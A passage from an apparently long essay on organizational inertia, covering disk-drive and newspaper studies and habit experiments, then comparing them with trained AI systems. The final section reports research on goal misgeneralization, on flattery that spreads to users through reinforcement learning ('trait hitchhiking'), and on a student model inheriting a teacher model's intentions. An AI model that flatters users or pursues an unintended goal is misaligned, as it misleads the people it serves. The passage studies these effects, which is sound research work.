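These profits went into a model of entry and innovation. Each year, a firm that makes only old drives can leave the industry, carry on, or pay a one-off cost to add the new drive. Apart from random differences in cost, it prefers adding the new drive to carrying on if

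*β*(*V*_both − *V*_old) > *κ*.

Here *V*_both is the firm's expected value next year if it makes both sizes, *V*_old is its expected value if it makes only the old one, and *κ* is the one-off cost. The factor *β*, which Igami set at 0.88, discounts next year's value to today's. Cannibalization reduces *V*_both, while the chance to preempt rivals makes early adoption more attractive.

Igami solved the model backwards from 1998, when 5.25-inch drives had almost vanished, and looked for the one-off costs that best explained what firms had done. Igami then reran the model, removing one motive at a time. Igami removed cannibalization by splitting every incumbent into two independent firms, one that kept the old drives and one that could make new drives with no old-drive sales to lose. Igami removed preemption by having firms ignore the effect of their own choices on their rivals.

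The table gives the results from the 2013 draft. The gap is the share of entrants that had adopted the new drive minus the share of incumbents that had, averaged over the first half of the period.

| Version of the model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives included | 10.3 |
| No cannibalization | 5.3 |
| No preemption | 16.5 |
| Same one-off cost for incumbents and entrants | 51.7 |

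Without cannibalization, the gap falls by about half. In the version published in 2017, Igami attributes at least 57 percent of the gap to cannibalization. Igami also finds that incumbents would have been even slower if they had not wanted to preempt rivals, and much slower without their cost advantage.

The draft also shows how a short delay can become permanent. In the model, an incumbent's chance of adopting the new drive in a given year rises to 37 percent as 1988 approaches, then drops to about 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and another firm that started making them could not expect to recover its costs.

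### What the model takes for granted

The main limit of Igami's model is that it treats firms as forward-looking and well informed. Firms have rational expectations, meaning that they correctly predict how likely their rivals are to enter, innovate or leave, and they know in advance how demand and production costs will develop. Igami then searches for the costs that would make the firms' actual choices sensible. If a firm ignored the new drive because its sales staff asked only existing customers, the model treats it as having faced high costs that year.

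The 57 percent is therefore an estimate of how much of the gap reasoned delay could explain if firms reasoned this well. It doesn't test whether they did, because a firm following an old rule and a firm protecting its profits would look the same in the data if they adopted in the same year.

Igami argues that assuming perfect foresight should not distort the comparison between incumbents and entrants, because all firms in the model hold the same beliefs. But real firms' beliefs may have differed. Seagate's executives argued in 1985 that a 3.5-inch drive could never match the larger drive's cost per megabyte, whereas Conner built a company on 3.5-inch drives. If incumbents were systematically more pessimistic than entrants, that pessimism caused part of the gap between them, and the model does not account for it.

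The model also depends on the two drives having competed for the same buyers. In Christensen's account, the first main buyers of 3.5-inch drives were makers of portable computers, who had little use for the larger size, so early sales to them would have displaced few 5.25-inch drives. If Christensen is right, Igami's model overstates how much incumbents stood to lose by moving in those early years, when their delay mattered most.

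The finding that incumbents had a cost advantage does not rule out that they were worse at innovating. In the draft, the one-off cost is 1.99 for an incumbent and 4.60 for an entrant, but the entrant's payment also buys a place in the industry, which it could later sell for 4.00. Igami acknowledges that only the remaining 0.60 may be the cost of the innovation itself. On that reading, entrants were better at innovating, as Henderson found among aligner makers, and incumbents had lower costs only because they had already paid to enter the industry.

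### Which incumbents moved

Comparing incumbents with one another avoids some of these problems. King and Tucci followed 174 organizations that made disk drives between 1976 and 1995 to see which entered the markets for 8-inch, 5.25-inch and 3.5-inch drives. They measured each firm's experience by the number of drives it had sold in older sizes, giving less weight to sales made long ago.

King and Tucci found that drive makers with more experience were more likely to enter new markets. A firm whose experience was one standard deviation above average had about 86 percent higher odds of entering a new market in a given year than an average firm, with other measured differences held constant. Two explanations of why leading firms fail predict the opposite. If routines harden with use, a firm that has made many old drives should find it harder to change. If firms delay to avoid cannibalization,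 those with the largest old business have the most to lose and should be slower to enter.

This result doesn't refute Igami, who compared incumbents with entrants and treated incumbents with the same products as alike. Experience may lower the cost of making a new drive by more than cannibalization lowers the gain from selling it. Larger incumbents may also have more to protect by preempting rivals. But the result is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that success in the old market makes a firm slow.

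King and Tucci also tested whether firms get better at adapting by doing it. They found no sign that an earlier move from one disk size to another helped by itself. They did find weak evidence that, among firms with the same sales experience and market position, those that had moved before were less likely to move again. King and Tucci suspect that some of these firms had struggled through the earlier change and lacked the resources for another. They add that firms that had moved before were not less likely to move again overall, because such firms also tended to have more sales experience and larger market shares.

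To judge whether the firms had chosen well, King and Tucci estimated what each group would have sold if it had made the opposite choice. The table gives their estimates of average future sales for firms that could have entered the 5.25-inch market.

| Firms | Sales with entry | Sales without entry |
|---|---|---|
| Those that entered | 87,000 drives | 6,000 drives |
| Those that stayed out | 18,000 drives | 3,000 drives |

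The firms that entered had more to gain than those that stayed out, as one would expect if managers recognized their own strengths. The firms that stayed out might still have sold six times as many drives by entering, so some may have missed a good opportunity. But the estimates cover sales rather than profits and leave out the cost of entry. If all the firms had entered, they would also have driven down one another's earnings.

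Long success probably didn't cause any mistakes made by the firms that stayed out, because they had less experience than the firms that entered. King and Tucci suggest that their managers may not have known the market well enough to see the opportunity, or that the firms may have lacked money. A firm with either problem is behind, but not because it still relies on a lesson that used to work.

The study is weaker on the few leading firms that Christensen's argument was mainly about. King and Tucci checked the five leading firms before each change and found no significant evidence that these firms were slower or less likely to enter. With so few firms, though, King and Tucci could easily have missed a real difference. They accept that experience may begin to do more harm than good in an industry's leaders. Disk drives also changed so often that firms' routines may have had little time to become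 fixed, so the result might be different in an industry that changes more slowly.

Firms were also more likely to enter a new market when it already had more competitors. *Competitor See, Competitor Do* describes entry into new markets as contagious, since incumbents are more likely to respond to an innovation when similar firms do. Managers might treat a rival's entry as information about demand, or they might copy it without much thought. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by checking whether firms respond more to rivals that are well placed to know the market.

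### Managers' attention

Neither disk-drive study measured what managers were thinking about. Kaplan (2008), in *Cognition, capabilities, and incentives*, tried to do so for 71 communications firms during the arrival of fibre optics, which carries data as light through glass. Chief executives' thinking, the firm's capabilities and its incentives were each separately associated with the firm's later investment in optical technology.

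Kaplan found that managers' thinking helped to predict investment even after taking incentives and capabilities into account, which is some evidence against a purely economic explanation. Incentives mattered as well, so the explanation is unlikely to be purely psychological either.

*Cognition and Renewal* studies when firms entered the same market. Firms whose chief executives focused their attention on fibre optics entered sooner, and firms whose chief executives focused on existing technologies made slower progress. The direction of cause is uncertain, because a chief executive who has already decided to enter a market will naturally give it more attention.

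Slow entry was not necessarily a mistake. The market for optical equipment collapsed in 2001, and a chief executive who had stayed with older products may have looked wise afterward. A link between attention and speed of entry therefore can't establish adaptation lag.

Kaplan's categories may also overlap. Henderson and Kaplan argue in *Inertia and Incentives* that incentives and beliefs develop together, so a statistical study might count part of the lag as an effect of incentives.

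### Google and chatbots

Google is a recent example of an incumbent that responded late and caught up. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. By 2022 the company had a chatbot called LaMDA, but the public had only limited access to it when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google announced a competitor, Bard, in February 2023, merged its two main AI laboratories in April and introduced its Gemini models in December. By 2025 its models were among the strongest available.

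Google may have had good reasons for its earlier caution. A chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce clicks on search advertisements, and false answers could damage people's trust in Google. Once OpenAI offered such a product, Google had less reason to protect its advertising by waiting, and it sped up.

The timing fits less well with a firm that looks for alternatives only after its results disappoint. Google reorganized its research before chatbots had visibly harmed its search advertising business, whose revenue grew in 2023. But its speed after November 2022 does not prove that the earlier delay was reasoned. Managers may not have seen the value of what they had until ChatGPT was released.

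Google was also unusually well placed to recover because it had the researchers, computers and money to build large models. Catching up in models does not guarantee that chatbots will ever be as profitable as search, the business at risk. One recovery also doesn't show how often incumbents in that position succeed.

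## Newspaper comparisons and laboratory experiments on habit

Google moved faster after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because its incentive was stronger or perhaps because it had belatedly recognized what chatbots were worth. To separate habit from incentive, researchers have to observe each on its own or hold one steady while the other changes. A study of American newspapers did the first, and laboratory experiments do the second by fixing the payoff of each choice.

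### Failing to spend and failing to work differently

Clark Gilbert (not the Richard Gilbert of the preemption model) studied how eight American newspapers owned by four parent companies responded to the internet. His article, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005), draws on interviews and company documents.

Clark Gilbert divided inertia into two failures, which ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* defines in a summary of later research. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what a firm invests in, and routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use the investment. A newspaper that underfunds its website shows resource rigidity. A newspaper that pays for a large website shows routine rigidity if its print editors fill the site with that morning's stories and its print salespeople offer the advertising space as an extra to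 their regular customers.

A sense of threat eased one of these failures and worsened the other. Once managers saw the internet as a danger to the newspaper, they committed serious money to digital ventures, but they also held more tightly to their print routines. Senior managers kept more decisions to themselves, and the ventures experimented less and relied on what the newspaper already had. Their websites largely reproduced the printed paper.

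A firm's spending on a new technology can therefore catch up while its ways of working still lag. The newspapers' spending followed their incentives, as models of preemption predict, but their ways of working did not. GCA, which produced chip-making equipment, had the same problem. It recognized the threat from Nikon but still could not build a machine as good.

In the 1990s, print still earned nearly all of a newspaper's profit, so reusing print stories was a cheap and sensible way for a newspaper to establish itself online while it waited to see what readers would do. Reuse is harder to defend for a newspaper that was spending heavily because it expected the internet to take its readers and advertisers, since they were unlikely to leave the printed paper for a copy of it.

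### Separate digital units

Newspapers that separated their digital venture from the print paper were more successful at changing how the venture worked. Its managers could treat the internet as an opportunity and try new products, while the parent company still felt threatened enough to keep funding them.

Eight newspapers are a small sample, but the bigger problem is that they may not be independent cases. Suppose that four of the eight had separated their ventures, and that only those four had developed new products. If separation made no difference, chance would produce this exact match once in 70 times. But if each parent company made the decision for both of its newspapers, there would be only four independent cases, two with separate ventures and two without, and chance would produce the same match once in 6 times.

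A more serious problem is that newspapers chose for themselves whether to separate their ventures. A publisher willing to give up control of the website may have been more willing to experiment in the first place. Separation also has a mixed record elsewhere. Henderson and Kaplan report that new units often struggle to revisit deeply held assumptions about the market and how the business should make money. Kodak, for example, still expected customers to want prints even after it had set up a separate digital division.

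In *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) tested Clark Gilbert's conclusions at German book retailers and European mobile telephone companies. They found that "threat" combined whether managers expect a loss or a gain with how much control they think they have over it, though the two can vary separately.

In these companies, the prospect of a loss led managers to commit money only when they felt moderately in control. The prospect of a gain could also lead them to commit money, if they thought the change was important and felt strongly in control of it. This contradicts Clark Gilbert's claim that a sense of threat was both necessary and sufficient for such spending. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*.

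Whether managers believe they can prevent a loss matters for distinguishing adaptation lag from other explanations of inaction. A manager who expects a loss and sees no way to prevent it has a good reason not to spend, and if the manager is right, the firm has no good option. A researcher who measured only the sense of threat might mistake this manager's inaction for inertia.

König and colleagues also found that the two kinds of rigidity can be connected. When managers expected a loss and felt little control, they held back money, which made old routines harder to change. For example, a digital team that can't afford its own salespeople has to use the newspaper's. Some of what looks like habit may therefore result from a small budget, though this can't explain the newspapers that spent heavily and still copied their print editions.

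The replication mostly supports the earlier study's findings on separate units. König and colleagues found that a separate unit develops its own identity, and that this identity makes its staff more likely to see a gain and to feel in control.

### Luchins's water jars

Unlike the newspapers and book retailers, the people in the psychologist Abraham Luchins's experiments had no old profits to protect. In *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), Luchins asked them to measure out an exact amount of water using three jars, A, B and C, and an unlimited supply of water.

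In one practice problem, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then use it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 100 units in B. The formula is B − A − 2C, and it solves all five practice problems. It also solves the next problems, which look no different but have a shorter solution.

| Problem | A | B | C | Target | Practised method | Short method |
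|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice (2) | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 6 = 100 | None |
| Test (7) | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 6 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| Test (8) | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 39 − 15 − 6 = 18 | 15 + 3 = 18 |
| Test (9) | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | Fails: gives 42 | 28 − 3 = 25 |
| Test (10) | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 48 − 18 − 8 = 22 | 18 + 4 = 22 |
| Test (11) | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 36 − 14 − 16 = 6 | 14 − 8 = 6 |

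People who had not done the practice problems usually found the short method. In one group of first-year college students who had done them, 77 percent of the solutions to problems 7 and 8 used the long method. Psychologists call this tendency to keep using a practiced method the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set or attitude.

Using the long method on problem 7 is reasonable. Suppose that looking for a shortcut takes five seconds and finding one saves ten. Looking is then worthwhile only if a shortcut is more likely than not to exist, and none of the five practice problems had one. A person who skips the search for this reason is making the same kind of calculation as a firm that decides not to search for a new product.

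Problem 9 weakens that defence. The practised method fails there, so anyone who solves the problem has to find the short method and learns that such solutions exist. Yet the students used the long method in more than 60 percent of their solutions to problems 10 and 11. A fall from 77 percent to somewhere in the sixties is a small correction after such a plain failure, even if one example may not convince everyone that shortcuts are worth looking for.

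### What weakens the effect

Luchins tried several ways to break the habit, including telling participants to pay more attention (Binz and Schulz, 2021). When he warned people "Don't be blind", more than half found the short solution A + C, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The warning evidently helped, but it did not work for everyone, even though it came from the experimenter and strongly implied that there was something to notice.

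Other remedies were less effective. In a later paper, excerpted by Psychology Software Tools, Luchins and Edith Luchins wrote that attempts to prevent or weaken the effect had mostly failed. Thinking aloud doesn't seem to help either. In *Why do people fail to see simple solutions* (Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić, 2020), the effect was as large for participants who thought aloud while working as for those who didn't.

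Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, found that people who solved more problems with the old method did worse afterwards. Luchins found that time pressure had a similar effect: schoolchildren relied more on the long method when they thought they were taking a speed test.

Kenneth McGraw and John McCullers used water-jar problems to test whether money makes people look harder for a new method in *Evidence of a Detrimental Effect of Extrinsic Incentives on Breaking a Mental Set* (1979). Students who had been promised money took longer than unpaid students to solve the problem on which the old method failed. A single experiment with small payments can't settle how executives respond to large bonuses, but it counts against the idea that people stick with an old method only because they don't care.

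### A routine that two people share

A firm's routines involve several people, each of whom knows only part of the work. *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (Cohen and Bacdayan, 1994) reproduced this feature in the laboratory with a two-player card game called Target the Two.

The game uses six cards, the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts and of clubs. Each player holds one card that the other can't see. The other four cards are on the board, two face down and two face up, and one of the face-up cards is in a place called the target. The players take turns either swapping the card they hold for one on the board or passing, and they finish when the 2 of hearts is on the target. One player, the Colorkeeper, can swap with the target only if both cards are the same colour, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if both have the same number. The experimenters pay the pair jointly for finishing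 quickly and in few moves, so neither player gains by refusing to cooperate.

Egidi (1994), in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour*, repeated the experiment with 32 pairs, who each played 40 hands. In Egidi's example deal, the 3 of clubs is on the target. The Colorkeeper has the 2 of hearts but can't play it there, because the colours differ. The Numberkeeper has the 4 of clubs, and the 2 of clubs lies face up.

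The pair can finish in four turns. The Colorkeeper swaps the 2 of hearts for the 2 of clubs, and the Numberkeeper picks up the 2 of hearts. The Colorkeeper then puts the 2 of clubs on the target, and the Numberkeeper replaces it with the 2 of hearts. The Colorkeeper can also keep the 2 of hearts and pass until the Numberkeeper has found the 3 of hearts and put it on the target. This takes at least five turns, and the Numberkeeper has to guess which face-down card to take. Waiting is better on other deals. If the Numberkeeper starts with the red card that matches the target's number, waiting takes only three turns.

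There are too many possible deals for players to memorize a sequence of moves for each one. Egidi concluded that they learn a few rules of the form "if I see this, I do that", some of which depend on what the partner has just done. The pair's routine emerges from both players' rules, although neither player knows all of it.

Cohen and Bacdayan had pairs of players practise a card game, then made them exchange roles and changed the winning card to the 2 of clubs. The pairs developed fast, reliable and repetitive patterns of play, and sometimes carried them over to situations they didn't fit. Cohen and Bacdayan argued that players store their parts of a routine in procedural memory, which people use for skills such as riding a bicycle. People use such skills more or less automatically and find them hard to put into words, so they may not notice when they are applying one in the wrong situation.

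A pair may do badly after the change because the task is unfamiliar, not because it has fallen back on an old habit. A later experiment with the same game avoided this problem by having one group practise on deals that suited one strategy and another group on deals that suited the alternative. Both groups then played the same series of deals. Each group continued to favour the strategy it had practised, and some players used theirs on every deal, even when it was inefficient. Since the deals and rules were now the same for both groups, the difference between them probably came from what they had practised.

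In Wollersheim and Heimeriks's *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, 84 pairs played up to 40 hands, took a ten-minute break, and then learned without warning that their roles and the winning card had changed. Wollersheim and Heimeriks divided the pairs by how much they earned after the change and combined them into groups of four for a larger version of the game. The groups of higher earners again coordinated more efficiently and showed "greater deliberation in action". Because the division did not account for what each pair had earned before the change, the higher earners may have been better at changing a routine or just better at cards.

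These players had some financial reason to avoid unnecessary moves. In the larger game, a group received one euro for each completed hand, minus five cents per move. A group whose routine took eight moves when five were enough earned 60 cents instead of 75, a fifth less. On average, each participant earned about 29 euros.

### Stronger routines and changed payoffs

In *The Effects of Routine Strength on Adaptation and Information Search in Recurrent Decision Making* (2001), Tilmann Betsch and colleagues varied the strength of the habit itself. Participants chose repeatedly among options in a computer simulation. Some repeated a successful choice often enough to form a strong routine, while others repeated it less often. When the payoffs changed so that the familiar choice was no longer the best, people with the stronger routine were slower to give it up.

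Everyone faced the same new payoffs, so differences in incentives can't explain this result. Differences in evidence might explain it, since someone who has seen an option succeed 30 times has more reason to trust it than someone who has seen it succeed 15 times.

Suppose the familiar option used to pay 10 and now pays 4, while another option pays 8. A person who judges the familiar option by its average payoff over all past trials will switch when that average falls below 8. After *n* trials at 10 and *k* trials at 4, this happens when

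(10*n* + 4*k*) / (*n* + *k*) < 8, or *k* > *n*/2.

People who average over all past trials will switch after 8 bad trials if they have had 15 good ones, and after 16 if they have had 30. They are slow to switch but not stubborn. Averaging is the right method if payoffs vary by chance around a fixed level, but not if that level has changed. After 30 payoffs of 10 followed by 16 payoffs of 4, they should have recognized that it had changed.

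In a later paper, *Oops, I Did It Again* (2004), Betsch and other colleagues studied people who already intended to abandon a routine choice. Under time pressure, these people often made the old choice anyway. Evidence can't explain this kind of lag, because they had already updated their beliefs.

### From the laboratory to the firm

People in these experiments keep using old methods even though they have no old profits to protect, so the experiments show that adaptation lag can occur without cannibalization. This is seldom possible to establish from a real firm's history. The experiments don't show how much of any firm's delay came from lag.

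The most obvious reason to doubt the comparison is that the stakes in the laboratory are low. A student who uses the long method with water jars loses a few seconds, while a newspaper that misjudges the internet may lose its business. Firms also have years to notice a mistake, can hire people to look for it, and have competitors whose success can alert them to it.

Other differences suggest that the experiments understate the problem. Luchins's participants formed their habit in five problems, whereas a newspaper's staff may have practised theirs for twenty years. Everyone could see at once whether a solution to a jar problem gave the right amount of water, but Kasper, which made chip-making equipment, could blame its machines' inaccuracy on its customers' processing. Kasper's engineers also had no one with an experimenter's authority to tell them that they were overlooking something.

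A firm also consists of many people, which can raise or lower its chance of adapting. Suppose five people work on a product and each has a 60 percent chance of seeing that the old method no longer fits. If any one of them can alert the rest and get the method changed, the firm has a 99 percent chance of adapting. If all five must see it for themselves before the work changes, the chance is only 8 percent. Both figures assume that the five think independently, and colleagues who learned the same routine together probably don't.

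Most firms are somewhere between these extremes. At the newspapers, a web editor who saw what online readers wanted still needed the agreement of print editors, salespeople and the publisher. A separate unit needs fewer people to agree, which could explain why the separated ventures changed more easily, even if their staff were no more perceptive than anyone else.

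## Predictions for trained AI systems, and experiments in training

Researchers can't rerun a newspaper's last twenty years with one detail changed, but they can do something close to that with a trained system, an AI model whose developers shaped its behaviour by adjusting it to score well on training data or tasks. They can train two copies that differ only in their training data or tasks, then change the task and count the errors. If outdated routines hold firms back, trained systems should make similar errors, as long as firms and trained systems are alike in the relevant ways.

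### How far the comparison holds

Many AI systems are trained by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task many times, and a program scores each attempt. The training software then adjusts the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Markets have a similar effect, since profitable firms grow and other firms copy them, so practices that have been profitable become more common.

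The resemblance to natural selection is exact in one respect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how any trait of a model's answers spreads during training, and it turned out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let *ω* be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, *T*, then changes by

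Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*),

the covariance of the two. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.4 times as likely and all others 0.9 times as likely. Flattery rises to 28 percent of answers, and the covariance is 0.08, the same eight points.

The calculation is the same whatever made the flattering answers score better. Even if they scored better only because they were more accurate, flattery spreads with them. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They also built a small artificial system that rewarded only the quality of an action, and a trait that tended to accompany quality became more common. A firm that has grown rich may likewise keep routines that had nothing to do with its success.

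Unlike a firm, a model has no old profits to protect, so avoiding cannibalization can't explain its delay in adapting. There may still be good grounds for a model to use an old method, as there were for Luchins's participants when five practice problems had given them no reason to look for a shortcut. An error counts as lag only if the model has had enough evidence of a change to outweigh its earlier experience.

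A model also has fewer chances to learn than a firm, which can learn every day. Developers usually fix a model's weights before release, so a failure in one task does not change how the model handles later ones. The model can still adjust to what it reads during a task, such as a note that a rule has changed. If it gets no such evidence, its errors show only a distribution shift, meaning that the situations it meets in use differ from those in its training.

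Developers can retrain or replace a model that does badly, which no board can do with a workforce. But some behaviour can survive the replacement if the new model learns from the old one's output. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes experiments in which a student model picked up a teacher model's intentions even though researchers had removed every example of the teacher acting on them from the training data. Levitt and March observed that new staff at a firm also learn rules without the experience behind them.

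Selection among whole models is a closer parallel to a market. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a population of copies that all follow the same policy and face the same situation at the same time. The copies may be instances of a model in use or successive versions of an agent (a system that takes actions). If a model always acts the same way, ten thousand copies of it will fail together, whereas ten scale makers with different routines are unlikely to.

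### Five predictions

Adaptation lag should be worse when a task still looks familiar after a change. Kasper, for instance, mistook Canon's redesigned aligner for a copy of its own. Researchers could test this by changing the same rule in two sets of tasks and altering the appearance of only one set. The prediction fails if the system wrongly applies the old rule just as often in the tasks that look different.

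A system may also describe the change correctly and still act the old way, as GCA and the newspapers Clark Gilbert studied did. Researchers could test this by asking a trained system to state the new rule and, separately, to do the task. If systems that stated the rule correctly followed it as reliably as systems that had never learned the old one, that would count against the prediction.

An AI system with an outdated method can be expected to blame bad results on the causes that were usual in its old setting, much as Kasper blamed its customers' processing. Suspecting the usual cause first is sensible, so a fair test has to include a result that this cause cannot explain. The prediction is wrong if systems that have experienced the old cause find the real cause as often as systems that haven't.

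Extra effort should raise a trained system's scores less on tasks where its old method fails than on equally hard tasks where the method still works. Effort might mean more time to reason for a language model, or more practice for a system still in training. GCA, similarly, was skilled at refining single components, but that was not enough to match Nikon. The prediction would be wrong if the gains were equal, which might happen if the system used the extra time to look for another method.

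Finally, longer success in one setting should make later change harder, as it did for Ford after the Model T. But the evidence from firms is mixed. King and Tucci found that more experienced disk drive makers were more likely to enter new markets. Researchers could train identical systems for different lengths of time on an old task, then measure how much practice each needs to learn a new one. It would count against the prediction if the systems trained longest needed no more practice than the others.

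### Running past the coin

One experiment on outdated behaviour uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

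In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. These cases were counted separately from failures of ability, in which the agent died or got stuck.

The agent had plenty of practice on varied levels, which the game generates automatically. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million training time steps and got the same result. Practice could improve the agent's running and jumping, but it gave the agent no reason to learn about coins, because running right earned the same reward. This result fits the prediction about effort, although a proper test would compare different amounts of training.

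When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent got much better at going for the coin. Shah and colleagues (2022) found in *Goal Misgeneralization* that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could collect coins anywhere in the level.

The habit was harder to break in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When they spread the cheese over a region around the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The agent loses little by heading for the corner if the cheese is nearby, so small variations may have done little to change its behavior.

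Another of their games is more like a firm's history. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only slowed it down. A company that grew up during a shortage might similarly go on stockpiling after the shortage ended.

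These experiments meet Griffiths and Bourrat's standard for a mismatch, because the behaviour, the setting in which it worked and the measure of success are all known. It is less clear that they show lag. The coin's new position and the extra keys were visible on the screen, but nothing in training had taught the agent to treat either as a sign that its method was out of date. Kasper, by contrast, had such a sign in the complaints from its own customers.

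Sometimes it isn't clear that the agent made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training had established whether colour or shape mattered, so both choices were equally consistent with that training.

The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward to expect. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned a direction, and the critic had learned a location. One part of a trained system can therefore act on something that another part has not learned. The prediction that a system can describe a change correctly and still act the old way depends on such a split, but in CoinRun both parts had learned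 the wrong thing.

### Repairs since CoinRun

Since Langosco and colleagues' experiments, researchers have clarified when goal misgeneralization is likely and found ways to reduce it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that misgeneralization can occur whenever the training environment is ambiguous between goals. If running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward in every level, the agent can't learn from more levels of the same kind which goal its developers meant.

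Levels that distinguish the two goals may be too rare to affect what an agent learns. Suppose the coin is away from its usual place in one level out of 1,000, and each coin earns a reward of 1. An agent that always runs right averages at least 0.999, while an agent that always fetches the coin averages 1. Training that maximizes average reward therefore barely favors the second agent. When the coin was moved in 2 percent of levels, the difference was evidently large enough to affect what the agent learned.

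*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training agents to minimize their largest expected regret instead of maximizing their average score. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus the score it got. Running right has a regret of 1 on the unusual level, however rare that level is, so training has to reduce it. The paper proves that maximizing the average score is vulnerable to goal misgeneralization when such levels are rare enough, and that minimizing the largest expected regret is not, even if training only comes close to the minimum. In experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary training but still failed sometimes.

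A firm that worked this way would focus on the few customers its routine served worst. Kasper might then have looked harder at its gap mechanism, even if few customers used it. But the method can only find situations that the training environment can produce, and the people who design that environment cannot include a change they have not imagined.

*CoinRun* reports another repair, in which an agent kept learning after the change. The agent continued to train on levels with the coin in new places, without any information about rewards there, and learned to go for the coin. This worked only because its weights could still change.

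### Learning to trust a hint

Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested one of the options. It earned a reward for the correct answer, whether or not it matched the hint.

They trained separate copies with hints that were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, and another copy with no hints. Each copy went through 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers to each question. They ran the whole experiment three times. To measure reliance on hints, they tested the copies on 512 other questions with wrong hints. They checked how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested a different wrong answer.

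Copies trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. The copies in each run practised on the same arithmetic problems, so the difference between them probably came from how reliable their training hints were.

Following the hints may have been a good rule during training. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a model that could not do the sum would double its score by following hints that were right half the time. The rule then failed in a setting that looked the same, because a wrong hint looks like a right one.

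But the model never learned during the test that the hints had become unreliable. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it could in principle have checked each sum, but a model this small may often get sums wrong. To show lag, researchers would have to tell the model that its last several hints had been wrong and see whether it kept following them.

### Loss of plasticity

Retraining may not always fix outdated behaviour, because a network trained on many tasks in a row can become worse at learning new ones, a problem known as loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on thousands of successive tasks using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart. The network's accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about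 the same as a much simpler, linear network. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2024.

The result shows that a long history of training can make later change harder. It does not quite fit the prediction, which is about long success at one thing, because the network had changed tasks repeatedly and still got worse at changing. The nearest parallel among firms is King and Tucci's weak evidence that, other things being equal, drive makers that had changed disk size before were less likely to do so again.

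Dohare and colleagues also cite research on "primacy bias", an effect in reinforcement learning where early learning harms later learning. This is closer to the prediction, because the harm comes from the early lessons themselves.

Old networks and old firms may be slow to adapt for quite different reasons. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on neurons that become dormant and on the curvature of the function that training is meant to minimize. Neither has much to do with the kind of mistaken belief about customers that can slow a firm.

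The problem is also at least partly curable. Dohare and colleagues found that existing methods eased it substantially in many cases, including Shrink and Perturb, which reduces the network's weights and adds a little random noise. They also introduced continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units, much as a firm might keep replacing a few of its least useful routines. Richard Sutton, one of the researchers, has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning, so he has a commercial interest in such methods working. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he considers a related problem, the loss of old skills while learning new ones, "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

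Reinforcement learning can also make a model try fewer methods. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies this "strategy collapse" in language models. In its equations, how much training changes a solution's probability depends on how probable the solution already is. The research group Geodesic describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*.

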